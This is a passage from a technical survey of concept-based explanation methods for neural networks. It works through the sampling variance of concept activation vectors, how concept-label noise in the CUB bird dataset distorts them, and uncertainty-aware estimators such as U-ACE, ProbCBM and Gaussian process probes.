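If both traces equal $t$ and the analyst has 50 concept examples, the variance with $N = 50$ random examples is $0.040t$. Raising $N$ to 500 lowers it to $0.022t$, and raising $N$ to 5,000 lowers it to $0.020t$. Adding more random examples cannot remove the remaining variance, because it comes from the concept examples. Using 100 examples of each kind also gives $0.020t$. Concept examples may resemble each other more than random examples do, in which case $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_x)$ is smaller than $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)$ and the minimum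 variance is lower, but still above zero.

An analyst can also use the formula to divide a budget between concept examples and random ones. If a labelled concept example costs $c$ times as much as a random one and the traces are equal, the variance for a given budget is smallest when $N/n = \sqrt{c}$. If a concept example costs a hundred times as much, the best split is ten random examples for every concept example. Above this ratio, money spent on random examples would reduce the variance more if it were spent on labelling.

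Whether $0.020t$ is small depends on the distance between the two groups' true means. If the squared distance is $0.1t$, two analysts who each collect 50 concept examples and use unlimited random examples will get CAVs with a cosine similarity of about 0.83, again assuming variation in many directions. At half that squared distance, the similarity drops to about 0.71. Each analyst would still see almost perfect agreement between their own runs if they reused the same concept pictures.

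Wenkmann and Garreau examined this source of noise in an appendix. They left the procedure for the random examples unchanged, varied the number of concept examples and drew a new set of these from a common pool for each CAV. For images, tabular data, text and image-text models, the variability of the CAV and of the sensitivities generally fell as the concept sets grew. The variability of the TCAV scores fell less smoothly, as it had when the number of random examples varied. Their practical recommendations concern only the random examples, but the formula suggests that an analyst with 50 concept pictures and access to a large unlabelled collection would gain more from finding more pictures of the concept. They caution that a larger set reduces the sampling noise without necessarily representing the concept any better, and if the extra pictures are mislabelled at the same rate as the old ones,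 that error does not average out.

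## The view that concept labels are a main source of error

An analyst who fits a CAV assumes that every picture labelled "striped" shows stripes and that few of the other pictures do. People who consider labels a main source of error doubt this. Annotators sometimes click the wrong box or overlook a small detail. They can also have good reason to be unsure, because a bird's tail is hidden or because people disagree about where red ends and reddish-brown begins. A second annotator can catch the mistakes but will be just as unsure about the hidden tail. In some recent work, a language model or an image-text model supplied the labels without anyone looking at the pictures.

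The harm from wrong labels depends less on how many there are than on whether the errors correlate with something else in the images. Errors with a common cause change the direction of a CAV, while random errors mostly make it noisier, which more data can offset.

### How 312 bird attributes became 112

Most studies of concept labels use CUB, the bird dataset on which Koh and colleagues tested their bottleneck models. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each labelled yes or no for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Each label came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. For the same species, some workers called the belly red and others called it rufous.

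Koh and colleagues cleaned these labels by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets it. They then kept only the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote. The vote assumes that all birds of a species look alike, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. It also assumes that every photograph shows every part of the bird.

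Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the cleaned labels with the original ones and found that they agree on only about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Agreement rises only to 84% for the labels that annotators were most certain of, so doubtful annotations explain little of the mismatch. Some mismatches occur because the relevant part is out of sight in the photograph. Others occur because the bird differs from most of its species, as females and males often do, and the vote replaces the annotator's correct label. The original labels also contain errors. For example, one photograph shows only a bird's head but has labels for its body and tail.

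*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that the cleaning improves accuracy but can make a model less fair. The cleaning also gives every species its own fixed list of attributes, so a network that recognises the species can get every concept right without looking for any of them. Many bottleneck models match about 95% of the cleaned labels, more than a model could match by reporting only what each photograph shows.

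The problem also affects explanations of models trained without concept labels. *Concept Gradient* (2022) used the same 112 cleaned attributes to explain three ordinary bird classifiers. Under these labels, the examples of "red wing" are all the photographs of certain species, whether or not a wing is visible. A CAV fitted to them may partly represent those species. The class score for one of the species would then rise along the CAV even if the classifier ignored wings.

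### Random errors shorten the vector

Let $\mu_1$ be the average representation of pictures that show the concept and $\mu_0$ the average for pictures that do not. Suppose a share $a$ of the positive examples lack the concept and a share $b$ of the negative examples have it. If the errors are random, the wrongly labelled pictures are otherwise typical of the group they really belong to. The expected means of the two labelled groups are then

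$$(1-a)\mu_1 + a\mu_0 \quad\text{and}\quad b\mu_1 + (1-b)\mu_0,$$

and their difference is

$$v = (1-a-b)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The CAV gets shorter but keeps its direction, as long as $a+b$ is below 1. The TCAV score doesn't depend on the CAV's length, so with unlimited data it would be the same as with perfect labels.

With limited data, the shorter CAV is less reliable, because the sampling noise does not shrink along with the vector. If $a=b=0.1$, the squared length of the CAV falls to 0.64 of its original value, so an analyst needs $1/0.64 \approx 1.56$ times as many examples to get the same signal-to-noise ratio. In the earlier case of two analysts with 50 concept pictures each, unlimited random examples and a squared distance of $0.1t$ between the true means, the CAVs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.76 instead of 0.83, and each analyst would need 78 pictures to get back to 0.83.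 Mixing two kinds of picture also increases the spread within each group, but here that adds less than 1% to the variance.

Random examples that happen to contain the concept have the same effect. Wenkmann and Garreau draw these examples uniformly from the training set, so $b$ is the concept's frequency in that set. A concept that appears in 5% of the pictures raises the required number of examples by about 11%, and one that appears in 40% multiplies it by 2.8.

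Labeling errors affect rare concepts most when annotators label a whole dataset. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show the concept and the annotators get 10% of all labels wrong. They correctly mark 90 of the 100 pictures but also mark 90 of the other 900, so half of the positive examples are wrong. The CAV shrinks to 0.49 of its length, and the analyst needs about four times as many examples. Someone who picks 50 striped pictures by hand can look at each one and avoid most of these errors. Labeling errors are therefore a small problem for hand-picked sets like those of Kim and colleagues and a larger one for datasets with hundreds of attributes.

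The result is exact only for the difference of means. A few errors can have more influence on a support vector machine, because mislabelled pictures tend to be among the examples that determine its boundary.

Regressions of a model's predictions on the labels themselves, as in the bedroom example, are more vulnerable to label errors. With one concept, the regression weight is the difference in average score between pictures with the label and pictures without it. By the same algebra, label errors shrink that weight by the factor $1-a-b$, which matters here because the size of the weight is the explanation. More data will not correct the shrinkage. With several concepts, some of the lost weight can move to other concepts that often appear in the same pictures.

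### Errors with a common cause turn it

Now suppose the annotators mistake fence bars for stripes, and a fifth of the positive examples are plain horses behind fences. In the two-dimensional example, the true concept examples have mean $(3,1)$ and the random examples have mean $(1,1)$. Let the second coordinate respond to fences, so that the wrongly labelled horses have mean $(1,6)$. The mean of the positive group is

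$$0.8\,(3,1) + 0.2\,(1,6) = (2.6,\,2),$$

and the CAV is $(1.6, 1)$. If the same share of errors had been random, the CAV would have been $(1.6, 0)$.

| Input | Gradient | Sensitivity, correct labels | Sensitivity, random errors | Sensitivity, fence errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.2) | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.2 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.1) | −1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

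Random errors leave the TCAV score at 0.75, but the fence errors lower it to 0.50. Adding more pictures labelled in the same way would not correct the concept's direction, just as it would not for the stripes from a clothing catalogue.

Saralajew and colleagues found a real case in the cleaned CUB labels. They trained a network that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which let them see exactly where the evidence for a concept came from. With the cleaned labels, the patch for a head concept was close to the head in 80% of cases, but the patch for a body concept was close to the body in only 18%. The network was mostly using the head to predict concepts of the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good guide to the species and the labels are the same for the whole species. With the original labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. Noisier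 labels thus gave body concepts that were better tied to the body. (For tails and legs the network still found the right place less than a tenth of the time.)

Their network learned from concept labels during training, so the percentages do not transfer to a CAV for an existing classifier. The mechanism should transfer, since a probe is also fitted to whatever separates the labelled groups. Even with correct labels, that can be something other than the concept, which is a separate problem.

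### When people are unsure

Forcing an unsure annotator to choose yes or no throws away information that a probe could use. Suppose the annotator instead gives each picture a probability $p_j$ that it shows the concept. The analyst can count the picture towards both groups, with weight $p_j$ in one and $1-p_j$ in the other. The concept mean becomes

$$\bar h_{\text{concept}} = \frac{\sum_j p_j\,h(x_j)}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

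If the probabilities are accurate for every kind of picture, this weighted mean approaches $\mu_1$ as the sample grows, the other approaches $\mu_0$, and the CAV doesn't shrink.

People's probability estimates are not that accurate. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people recruited online to describe two CUB photographs each. For each of 28 groups of attributes, such as wing colour, participants chose the plausible values and gave each one a probability. This produced 4,984 sets of probabilities. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, though partly because they correctly gave zero to rare values such as purple. They tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues judged calibration against the CUB labels averaged over each species,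 which they acknowledge are not definitive ground truth. By this measure, a participant who is reasonably unsure about a tail hidden in the photograph can be counted as wrong.

Collins and colleagues also tested what happens when an unsure person corrects a bottleneck model. Models trained only on yes-or-no labels benefited much less from uncertain corrections than from certain ones, and some of the participants' answers turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training hurt performance. The original CUB annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the number that the researchers substituted for "probably" sometimes changed the results greatly. These tests concern models trained through concepts, but anyone who fits a probe to such labels faces the same problem of turning words into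 numbers.

Averaging more opinions helps when a bird has a definite tail colour that one annotator misjudged. It can't settle whether a belly is red or rufous if people use the words differently. Two analysts with different boundaries for "red" are measuring two concepts, and their CAVs should differ. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, built a bottleneck model that reports epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. The model uses disagreement between several concept predictors to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. For aleatoric uncertainty, it has a separate output trained to match disagreement between annotators. They suggest collecting more data where the predictors disagree and sending ambiguous cases to a person.

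### What wrong labels do to models trained on them

The largest losses come from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupt the labels. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label with a fixed probability in CUB and in AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. They trained the concept predictor and the class predictor separately or jointly.

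| Training | Labels flipped | CUB: concepts correct | CUB: species correct | AwA2: concepts correct | AwA2: animals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| Separate | 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| Separate | 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |
| Joint | 20% | 78.4% | 69.2% | 70.1% | 83.0% |
| Joint | 40% | 57.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 81.7% |

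Wrong class labels did far less damage than wrong concept labels. In a test on synthetic puzzle boards, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) likewise found that flipping 30% of the labels for the final answer lowered a bottleneck model's performance by about five percentage points and an ordinary network's by about twenty.

With joint training, the AwA2 model still classified most animals correctly when its concept predictions were little better than chance. The concept values were evidently carrying information about the animal, regardless of which concepts they were supposed to represent. Someone who checked only the model's accuracy on animals would have no reason to distrust its explanations.

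The concept accuracy of 85.4% with separate training is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that always answers "absent" is right 90% of the time about a concept that appears in one picture in ten. Park and colleagues found that about 23% of the concepts were vulnerable, meaning that they lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model was right about these concepts only 39.6% of the time, and about the others 98.6% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable concepts are more ambiguous or rarer, but they flipped the labels without regard to ambiguity, and rarity fits the arithmetic better. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight were all vulnerable. For one species, Le Conte's sparrow, the ranking of the most important concepts stayed mostly the same with 20% wrong labels but not with 40%.

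When an analyst fits CAVs to an existing classifier, bad labels in the concept dataset do not reduce the classifier's accuracy. Noisy labels still harm the estimates for some concepts more than others, so the estimates for rare concepts deserve less trust than those for common ones.

Park and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation, is a training method that favours parameter values at which small changes hardly increase the error. It raised species accuracy by 4.7 points with no labels flipped, 3.9 points with 20% flipped, and only 1 point with 40% flipped, so it improves training in general more than it counteracts wrong labels. The second is to have a person correct the concepts that the model is least sure about. With 20% of the labels wrong, ten corrections per picture raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, or to 85.1% when combined with sharpness-aware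 minimisation. With 40% wrong, the combination reached only 12.4%.

In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead changed the penalty for wrong concept predictions. During training, the model draws a concept value at random from its own predicted probabilities and learns from the recorded label only when the two differ. They prove that wrong labels disturb each training step less under this method, but the proof relies on every step being smaller. If the model gives the recorded label probability $\pi$, the method multiplies the usual step by $1-\pi$, so the step shrinks most when the model gives the label a high probability and hardly at all when it gives the label a very low one.

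Their experiments are better evidence than the proof. In one, they flipped between 10% and 40% of the CUB labels, with more flips where the original annotator had been less certain. The flips lowered a jointly trained bottleneck model's species accuracy from 75.3% to 73.3% with the usual penalty, and from 80.0% to 79.3% with the new one. They also measured how well the concept predictions ranked pictures with the concept above pictures without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This score fell from 0.937 to 0.876 with the usual penalty and from 0.952 to 0.913 with the new one. Neither Park and colleagues nor Penaloza and colleagues tried their remedies on probes for an existing model.

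Penaloza and colleagues also point out that training software routinely crops pictures at random, which can cut off the part a label describes. An analyst fitting a CAV can avoid this by checking labels against the cropped pictures that the model being explained receives.

### Labels made by another model

Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of the 112 attributes each CUB species has. They report that its labels had a similarity of only 21.8% to the human labels. Random guessing would match about half of yes-or-no labels, so this figure presumably isn't just the percentage of labels that matched. Yet a bottleneck model trained on ChatGPT's labels got 68.5% of species right, compared with 74.3% for the one trained on human labels.

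The small loss probably has little to do with the quality of the labels. ChatGPT described species rather than photographs, so each species again had a fixed list of attributes. A network can learn such a list as a code for the species even if half of it is false. *CI-CBM* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that learns new classes in stages. Its accuracy on a set of 100 classes fell only from 68.8% to 67.9% when random noise as strong as the signal was added to the scores that link images to concepts. In both cases the classifier lost little accuracy when the concept information was bad, but this does not show that its concepts still matched their names.

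Random noise also tends to do less harm than the errors of a labelling model, which can be systematic. If the model labels every bird on water a seabird, it will repeat that mistake on new pictures, and the CAV for "seabird beak" will turn towards water, just as the fence errors turned the CAV for stripes. An analyst can look for this by checking about a hundred labels by hand and noting how many are wrong and what the wrongly labelled pictures have in common.

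## The view that uncertainty about concepts must be modelled

Checking a hundred labels by hand tells an analyst how far to trust one concept, but neither TCAV nor a regression can use that information. Both treat every concept activation as accurate. Piratla and colleagues consider this the central mistake in how people compute concept explanations. They want an estimator that accounts for how uncertain each concept is and gives less weight to the uncertain ones. In an early workshop version of their work, they stated without qualification that explanations are unstable because the estimates do not model noise.

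Proponents of this view are right that an estimator with no restraint on its weights can produce badly misleading explanations. Their case that the restraint must depend on each concept's uncertainty is weaker, and a drawback of their method is that it treats a concept nobody can measure as one that doesn't matter.

### How doubt becomes importance

Suppose an analyst explains a scene classifier with photographs of city streets in summer and includes "snow" in the list of concepts. No photograph shows snow, so the activations for "snow" vary with whatever else its direction picks up, perhaps white walls. If white walls help to predict "hospital", the regression will give "snow" a weight. An ambiguous concept causes similar trouble. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and its activations mix the two. A concept may also be missing from the explained model. A network that sorts objects by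 shape may have discarded information about their colour, but fitting a probe for "red" will still produce a CAV, as it would for any concept.

Regression can turn such doubtful activations into very large weights. Take a representation with two independent entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the class score be $h_1$. The list has two concepts, both almost entirely about $h_2$:

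$$a_1 = 0.02\,h_1 + 0.98\,h_2, \qquad a_2 = 0.01\,h_1 + 0.99\,h_2.$$

Neither concept has much to do with the class score, so both importance scores ought to be close to zero. But a regression looks for the weighted sum that reproduces the class score, and there is an exact one:

$$99\,a_1 - 98\,a_2 = (1.98 - 0.98)\,h_1 + (97.02 - 97.02)\,h_2 = h_1.$$

The regression therefore gives importance scores of 99 and −98. These scores reproduce the class score perfectly but are useless for telling which concepts matter. The formula is also fragile, because independent errors with a standard deviation of only 0.01 in the two activations would give the reconstructed score an error of about 1.4, which is more than the class score usually varies.

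Piratla and colleagues generalise this case by replacing the overlaps 0.02 and 0.01 with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The weights are then $(1-\beta_2)/(\beta_1-\beta_2)$ and $-(1-\beta_1)/(\beta_1-\beta_2)$, so they grow without limit as the two overlaps approach each other. They also experimented with a small network that sorts images of plain colours. When the list held only concepts that did not separate the classes, ordinary regression gave these concepts weights well away from zero, while their own estimator kept the weights small. The effect can therefore occur in a trained network, though this one is far simpler than a classifier of photographs.

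### U-ACE step by step

Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations (U-ACE) is an estimator in the regression family, but it obtains the concept activations and penalises the weights differently from other methods in that family.

The analyst supplies only the name of each concept, with no labelled pictures. U-ACE passes the name to CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for pictures, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Let $t_k$ be CLIP's vector for the name of concept $k$ and $\phi(x)$ its vector for picture $x$. The inner product $t_k \cdot \phi(x)$ scores how well the picture fits the name. Testing thousands of concepts therefore takes little effort, but CLIP is in effect labelling the pictures and can introduce systematic errors, as any labelling model can.

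The scores so far come from CLIP and carry no information about the explained model. U-ACE next chooses a vector $v_k$ in the explained model's representation space to maximise the cosine similarity between the scores $v_k \cdot h(x_i)$ and CLIP's scores across the probe dataset. The maximum is $\cos(\alpha_k)$. A value near 1 means that the explained model's representation contains the information CLIP uses to score the concept. The value should be lower if the model has discarded the concept, or if CLIP's scores are mostly noise because no picture shows it.

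When the representation has more dimensions than there are pictures, a perfect match proves as little here as it does for a linear probe. So $\cos(\alpha_k)$ is informative only if the probe dataset has many more pictures than the representation has dimensions, or if the analyst measures the match on pictures left out of the fit.

Now U-ACE computes an activation for each picture, along with an error. Let $\theta_k(x)$ be the angle between $t_k$ and $\phi(x)$. If the direction that the explained model uses for the concept lies at an angle $\alpha_k$ from CLIP's direction, then its angle to the picture is somewhere between $\theta_k - \alpha_k$ and $\theta_k + \alpha_k$. The cosine of that angle therefore lies within

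$$\cos(\theta_k \pm \alpha_k) = \underbrace{\cos\theta_k\cos\alpha_k}_{\text{activation } m_k(x)} \mp \underbrace{\sin\theta_k\sin\alpha_k}_{\text{error } s_k(x)}.$$

Reading $\alpha_k$ as an angle in CLIP's space is an approximation. U-ACE measured $\alpha_k$ between two lists of scores, and this angle matches the one in CLIP's space only if the pictures' CLIP vectors spread equally in all directions. The vectors of real photographs will not do so exactly.

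For a picture with $\cos\theta_k = 0.3$, the formula gives the following values.

| Match $\cos\alpha_k$ | Activation | Error | Relative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 148 |

Even with a match of 0.95, the error is slightly larger than the activation. These errors are bounds, not standard deviations, so their absolute size means little. U-ACE relies on their relative size, because a single constant sets the overall strength of the penalty.

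The penalty comes from a prior, an assumption about the weights made before the regression is fitted to the class scores. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the average of $s_k(x)$ over the probe dataset. U-ACE assumes that the weight of concept $k$ is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $1/(\lambda\epsilon_k^2)$, so the distribution is narrower for more uncertain concepts. The product $w_k\epsilon_k$ is roughly the error that the concept adds to the explanation of the class score, and the prior gives this product the same variance for every concept.

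Combining the prior with the data gives a *posterior*, the distribution of the weights once the class scores are known. Let $M$ be the table of activations $m_k(x_i)$, with one row per picture and one column per concept, let $y$ be the list of class scores, and let $1/\beta$ be the variance of the part of the scores that the concepts cannot explain. Then the posterior is again a bell curve, with covariance and mean

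$$\Sigma = \left(\beta M^\top M + \lambda\,\operatorname{diag}(\epsilon_1^2,\dots,\epsilon_m^2)\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \beta\,\Sigma M^\top y.$$

The importance score of concept $k$ is $\mu_k$, and the square root of the $k$-th diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ is its standard deviation. Readers who know ridge regression will recognise the mean. It minimises

$$\beta\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_k w_k m_k(x_i)\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_k \epsilon_k^2 w_k^2,$$

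which is least squares with a separate penalty for each concept. The last column of the table compares these penalties. A poorly matched concept has smaller activations and needs a larger weight to contribute the same amount to the class score. Allowing for this, the penalty on a given contribution grows as $\tan^2\alpha_k$, so a concept with a match of 0.50 pays about 148 times as much as one with a match of 0.99.

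### What the penalty does, and what its interval hides

A small penalty corrects the extreme weights in the example, 99 and −98. If both concepts have the same error, adding $0.001\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the average squared error reduces the weights to 4.9 and −4.8. Raising the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 reduces them to 0.06 and −0.04.

But this calculation gave both concepts the same penalty and used no information about how uncertain either was, so ordinary ridge regression would have done as well. The example is an argument against regression without a penalty. Only experiments can justify U-ACE in particular, by showing that it matters which concepts get a larger penalty.

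The posterior standard deviation also needs careful interpretation. The formula for $\Sigma$ implies that a weight's posterior standard deviation can never exceed its prior one, $1/(\sqrt{\lambda}\,\epsilon_k)$, which shrinks as the error grows. With the errors in the table, this limit for a concept with a match of 0.50 is about a sixth of the limit for one with a match of 0.99. The concepts the analyst knows least about can therefore have the smallest weights and quite narrow intervals around them.

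The scene classifier may rely heavily on snow when it recognises a ski resort. If U-ACE detects that "snow" can't be measured on the photographs of streets in summer, it will report an importance close to zero with a small standard deviation. A reader would take this as evidence that snow doesn't matter to the classifier, but these photographs can't show whether it does. U-ACE thus avoids overstating a concept's importance at the risk of understating it. That is often the better risk for a short explanation meant to list only well-supported concepts, but an auditor looking for a forbidden concept would rather have it falsely flagged than missed. Publishing $\cos\alpha_k$ next to each score would let readers tell "unimportant" from "not measurable here".

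### The claim about long lists of concepts

Piratla and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that, with ordinary regression, the probability that the one relevant concept ranks first falls exponentially as irrelevant concepts are added to the list. If true, this would be a strong reason to distrust any regression over hundreds of concepts that ignores uncertainty.

Suppose the class score is $w \cdot h(x)$, where $w$ has length 1, and the relevant concept's CAV is exactly $w$. Its score is 1. An irrelevant concept has a true direction $u$ of length 1, perpendicular to $w$, but the analyst only has a noisy version $v = u + e$, in which each of the $d$ entries of $e$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. In a space with many dimensions such vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each regression weight is approximately

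$$\frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|^2} = \frac{e \cdot w}{\|v\|^2}.$$

The numerator has standard deviation $\sigma$. If the denominator were the squared length of $u$, which is 1, the weight would also have standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, an irrelevant concept would have a 2.3% chance of getting a larger weight than the relevant one, and among 100 irrelevant concepts, at least one would do so 90% of the time.

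However, the noise makes the vector longer, so the denominator, its squared length, has an expected value of $1 + d\sigma^2$ rather than 1. The proof leaves out the term $d\sigma^2$, which is large in the situation the proof is about. For $d = 512$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the squared length is about 129 and the weight's standard deviation is about 0.004 instead of 0.5.

With the term restored, the standard deviation is

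$$\frac{\sigma}{1 + d\sigma^2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{d}},$$

and it reaches this maximum at $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 512$ the maximum is about 0.02. More noise than that makes irrelevant weights smaller, because the CAV grows faster than its accidental overlap with $w$. The relevant concept's score of 1 is then at least 45 standard deviations away from a typical irrelevant score, and no list that anyone could write down would be long enough to close the gap. (Fitting all the concepts jointly works even better in this idealised case. If the relevant CAV is exactly right and no CAV is a combination of the others, a weight of 1 on the relevant concept and 0 on the rest reproduces the class score perfectly.)

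So the proof does not support the claim. Irrelevant concepts may still do harm in practice, because real concepts correlate with each other and with the class, and a probe dataset contains a limited number of images. The example with overlaps of 0.02 and 0.01 shows one way this can happen, and it doesn't depend on the missing term. Whether long lists obscure the relevant concepts has to be judged from the experiments.

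### What the experiments support

The cleanest tests use classifiers whose behaviour is known in advance. Piratla and colleagues added a tag to training images so that a network could learn to rely on it, and varied how strongly the tag correlated with a class. The importance U-ACE assigned to the tag tracked these changes well. U-ACE also continued to rank the relevant concepts highly after they added 50 nuisance concepts to the list, which is direct evidence on the question the proof leaves open.

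A larger test used existing image classifiers and spurious features documented in earlier research. A spurious feature is something a classifier responds to although it isn't part of the object. U-ACE searched a bank of thousands of concepts for these features and ranked 36 of 40 in the top 50. This is probably the paper's most useful result for someone debugging a classifier, because it shows that text-specified concepts and a penalised regression can narrow thousands of candidates to a list that a person can read. The test doesn't show how much modelling the uncertainty contributed to this result.

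To compare U-ACE with other methods, they explained a scene classifier on two annotated image datasets, ADE20K and Pascal. There is no ground-truth explanation for such a classifier, so they used a regression of its predictions on the human labels as a reference, like the one behind the bedroom example. They measured how far each method's importance scores were from this reference. The distance was 0.09 on ADE20K and 0.11 on Pascal for U-ACE, against 0.13 and 0.41 for TCAV. This comparison somewhat favours U-ACE because the reference, like U-ACE, is a regression, while TCAV scores measure something else.

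The lead is smaller against a plain regression with a carefully tuned penalty, which is a fairer comparison. The last column of the next table shows how much each method's scores changed when the analyst switched from one collection to the other but kept the same classifier.

| Method | Distance from reference, ADE20K | Distance from reference, Pascal | Drift between collections |
|---|---|---|---|
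| U-ACE | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Plain regression, tuned | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Label-based reference | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

On Pascal, tuning the plain regression removes the difference entirely. U-ACE still drifts much less, which is an advantage when two analysts with different pictures want to reach similar conclusions.

The drift of the reference makes that advantage harder to interpret. A small distance from the reference proves little unless the reference is close to the truth on both collections. If it is, the truth about this classifier changes by 0.41 from one collection to the other, and a good estimate should change about as much. By the triangle inequality, a method within 0.09 of one reference and 0.11 of the other must drift by at least 0.21 when the references are 0.41 apart. The reported drift of 0.19 is just below that, so the comparisons presumably cover different sets of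 concepts. In any case, U-ACE can't be both much steadier than the reference and close to it on both collections.

On CUB, the bird dataset, U-ACE's advantage over the other methods nearly vanished. The benefit of modelling uncertainty evidently depends on the dataset and the concept list. It plausibly helps most when the list is long and many of its concepts are absent or hard to detect, whereas CUB's list consists of attributes chosen because they describe birds.

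### Why repeated fits measure something else

Piratla and colleagues tested whether repeated runs, which Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging, can estimate uncertainty. They fitted the concepts 100 times, took the spread of the results as each concept's uncertainty, and compared it with how often the concept predictions were wrong. The cosine similarity between the two was −0.13, versus 0.36 for U-ACE's own error estimate.

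The spread across repeated fits is expected to match the error rate poorly, because it reflects sampling noise, which is small when there are many examples. If the explained model does not encode a concept, all 100 fits can still produce nearly the same useless vector, so the spread is tiny while the error rate is high. A concept with few examples can have a large spread even though the model represents it well. Wenkmann and Garreau show how to reduce the spread, and its failure to predict other kinds of error does not undermine their result.

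The similarity of 0.36 is also unimpressive. Spreads and error rates are never negative, so a cosine similarity of −0.13 between them is possible only if something like an average was subtracted first. The measure then works much like a correlation, and 0.36 means that U-ACE's error gives a rough indication of which concepts are unreliable.

*ConceptSMILE* (2026), a set of checks for concept explanations, measures consistency and faithfulness separately. It measures consistency by the variance of each importance score over repeated runs, and faithfulness by whether the scores match how the prediction responds when the input changes.

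### Models that report doubt about each picture

Other researchers build the uncertainty into the predictive model itself. *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) starts from photographs in which a bird's tail or belly is out of view. An ordinary bottleneck model still has to return one number for "tail colour", and that number can appear as certain as any other.

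Their model, ProbCBM, represents each concept in a picture by a bell-shaped cloud in a small vector space. The network predicts the centre of the cloud and its width in every dimension. Training also places two fixed points in the space, $z^+$ for "present" and $z^-$ for "absent". For a vector $z$ drawn from the cloud, the probability that the concept is present is

$$p(\text{present} \mid z) = s\big(a\,(\|z - z^-\| - \|z - z^+\|)\big),$$

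where $s$ turns any number into a probability and $a$ is a positive number that the model learns. Averaging over several draws gives the prediction. The width of the cloud, averaged over the dimensions as a geometric mean, is the concept's uncertainty. An extra term in training stops the clouds from shrinking to points. Since the class prediction comes from a linear function of all the concept vectors, the width of the clouds carries through to it, and the model can trace an uncertain classification back to an uncertain concept.

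The uncertainty estimates were sensible in most of the tests. When Kim, Jung and colleagues covered a patch of 64 by 64 pixels in the centre of bird photographs, uncertainty rose in a larger share of the pictures than with an ordinary bottleneck model. Test pictures with higher uncertainty also had lower accuracy, and a person who corrected the most uncertain concepts first fixed wrong classifications faster than one who corrected concepts in random order. The model's species accuracy on CUB was 71.8%, against 70.8% for the ordinary version. Using single points instead of clouds gave almost the same accuracy, so the clouds are useful for warning of possible errors rather than for improving predictions.

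Penaloza and colleagues object that ProbCBM often assigns low uncertainty to concepts that are visibly unclear in a photograph. They acknowledge that their examples are limited in scope, and they were comparing ProbCBM with their own method. Still, there is reason to expect some problem of this kind, because ProbCBM was trained on the cleaned CUB labels. A network that recognises the species from the head can assign high confidence to the "right" label for a hidden tail, and that confidence would be correct by the standard of those labels.

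Researchers have since modelled uncertainty in other steps of a bottleneck model. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) replaces the final classifier with one typical list of concepts per class. The model assigns a picture to the class whose list is nearest to the picture's predicted concepts, and uses the distance to that list to estimate how uncertain the decision is. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) quantifies the uncertainty of each concept label supplied by a language model, with guarantees that do not assume a particular data distribution, and uses that uncertainty in training.

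All of these models estimate how sure one can be that a concept is present in a picture. Like other bottleneck models, they explain only their own predictions, and ProbCBM needs concept labels for training. U-ACE estimates how much a concept matters to a prediction, which can be uncertain even when the concept is clearly present.

### A distribution over probes

*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) probes an existing model with a distribution of classifiers rather than a single linear one. The distribution initially includes linear classifiers that point in every direction, and each labelled example shifts it towards those that agree with the label. If the classifiers still disagree about a new picture, the analyst has too few examples, but if they agree that the probability is about one half, the concept itself is fuzzy.

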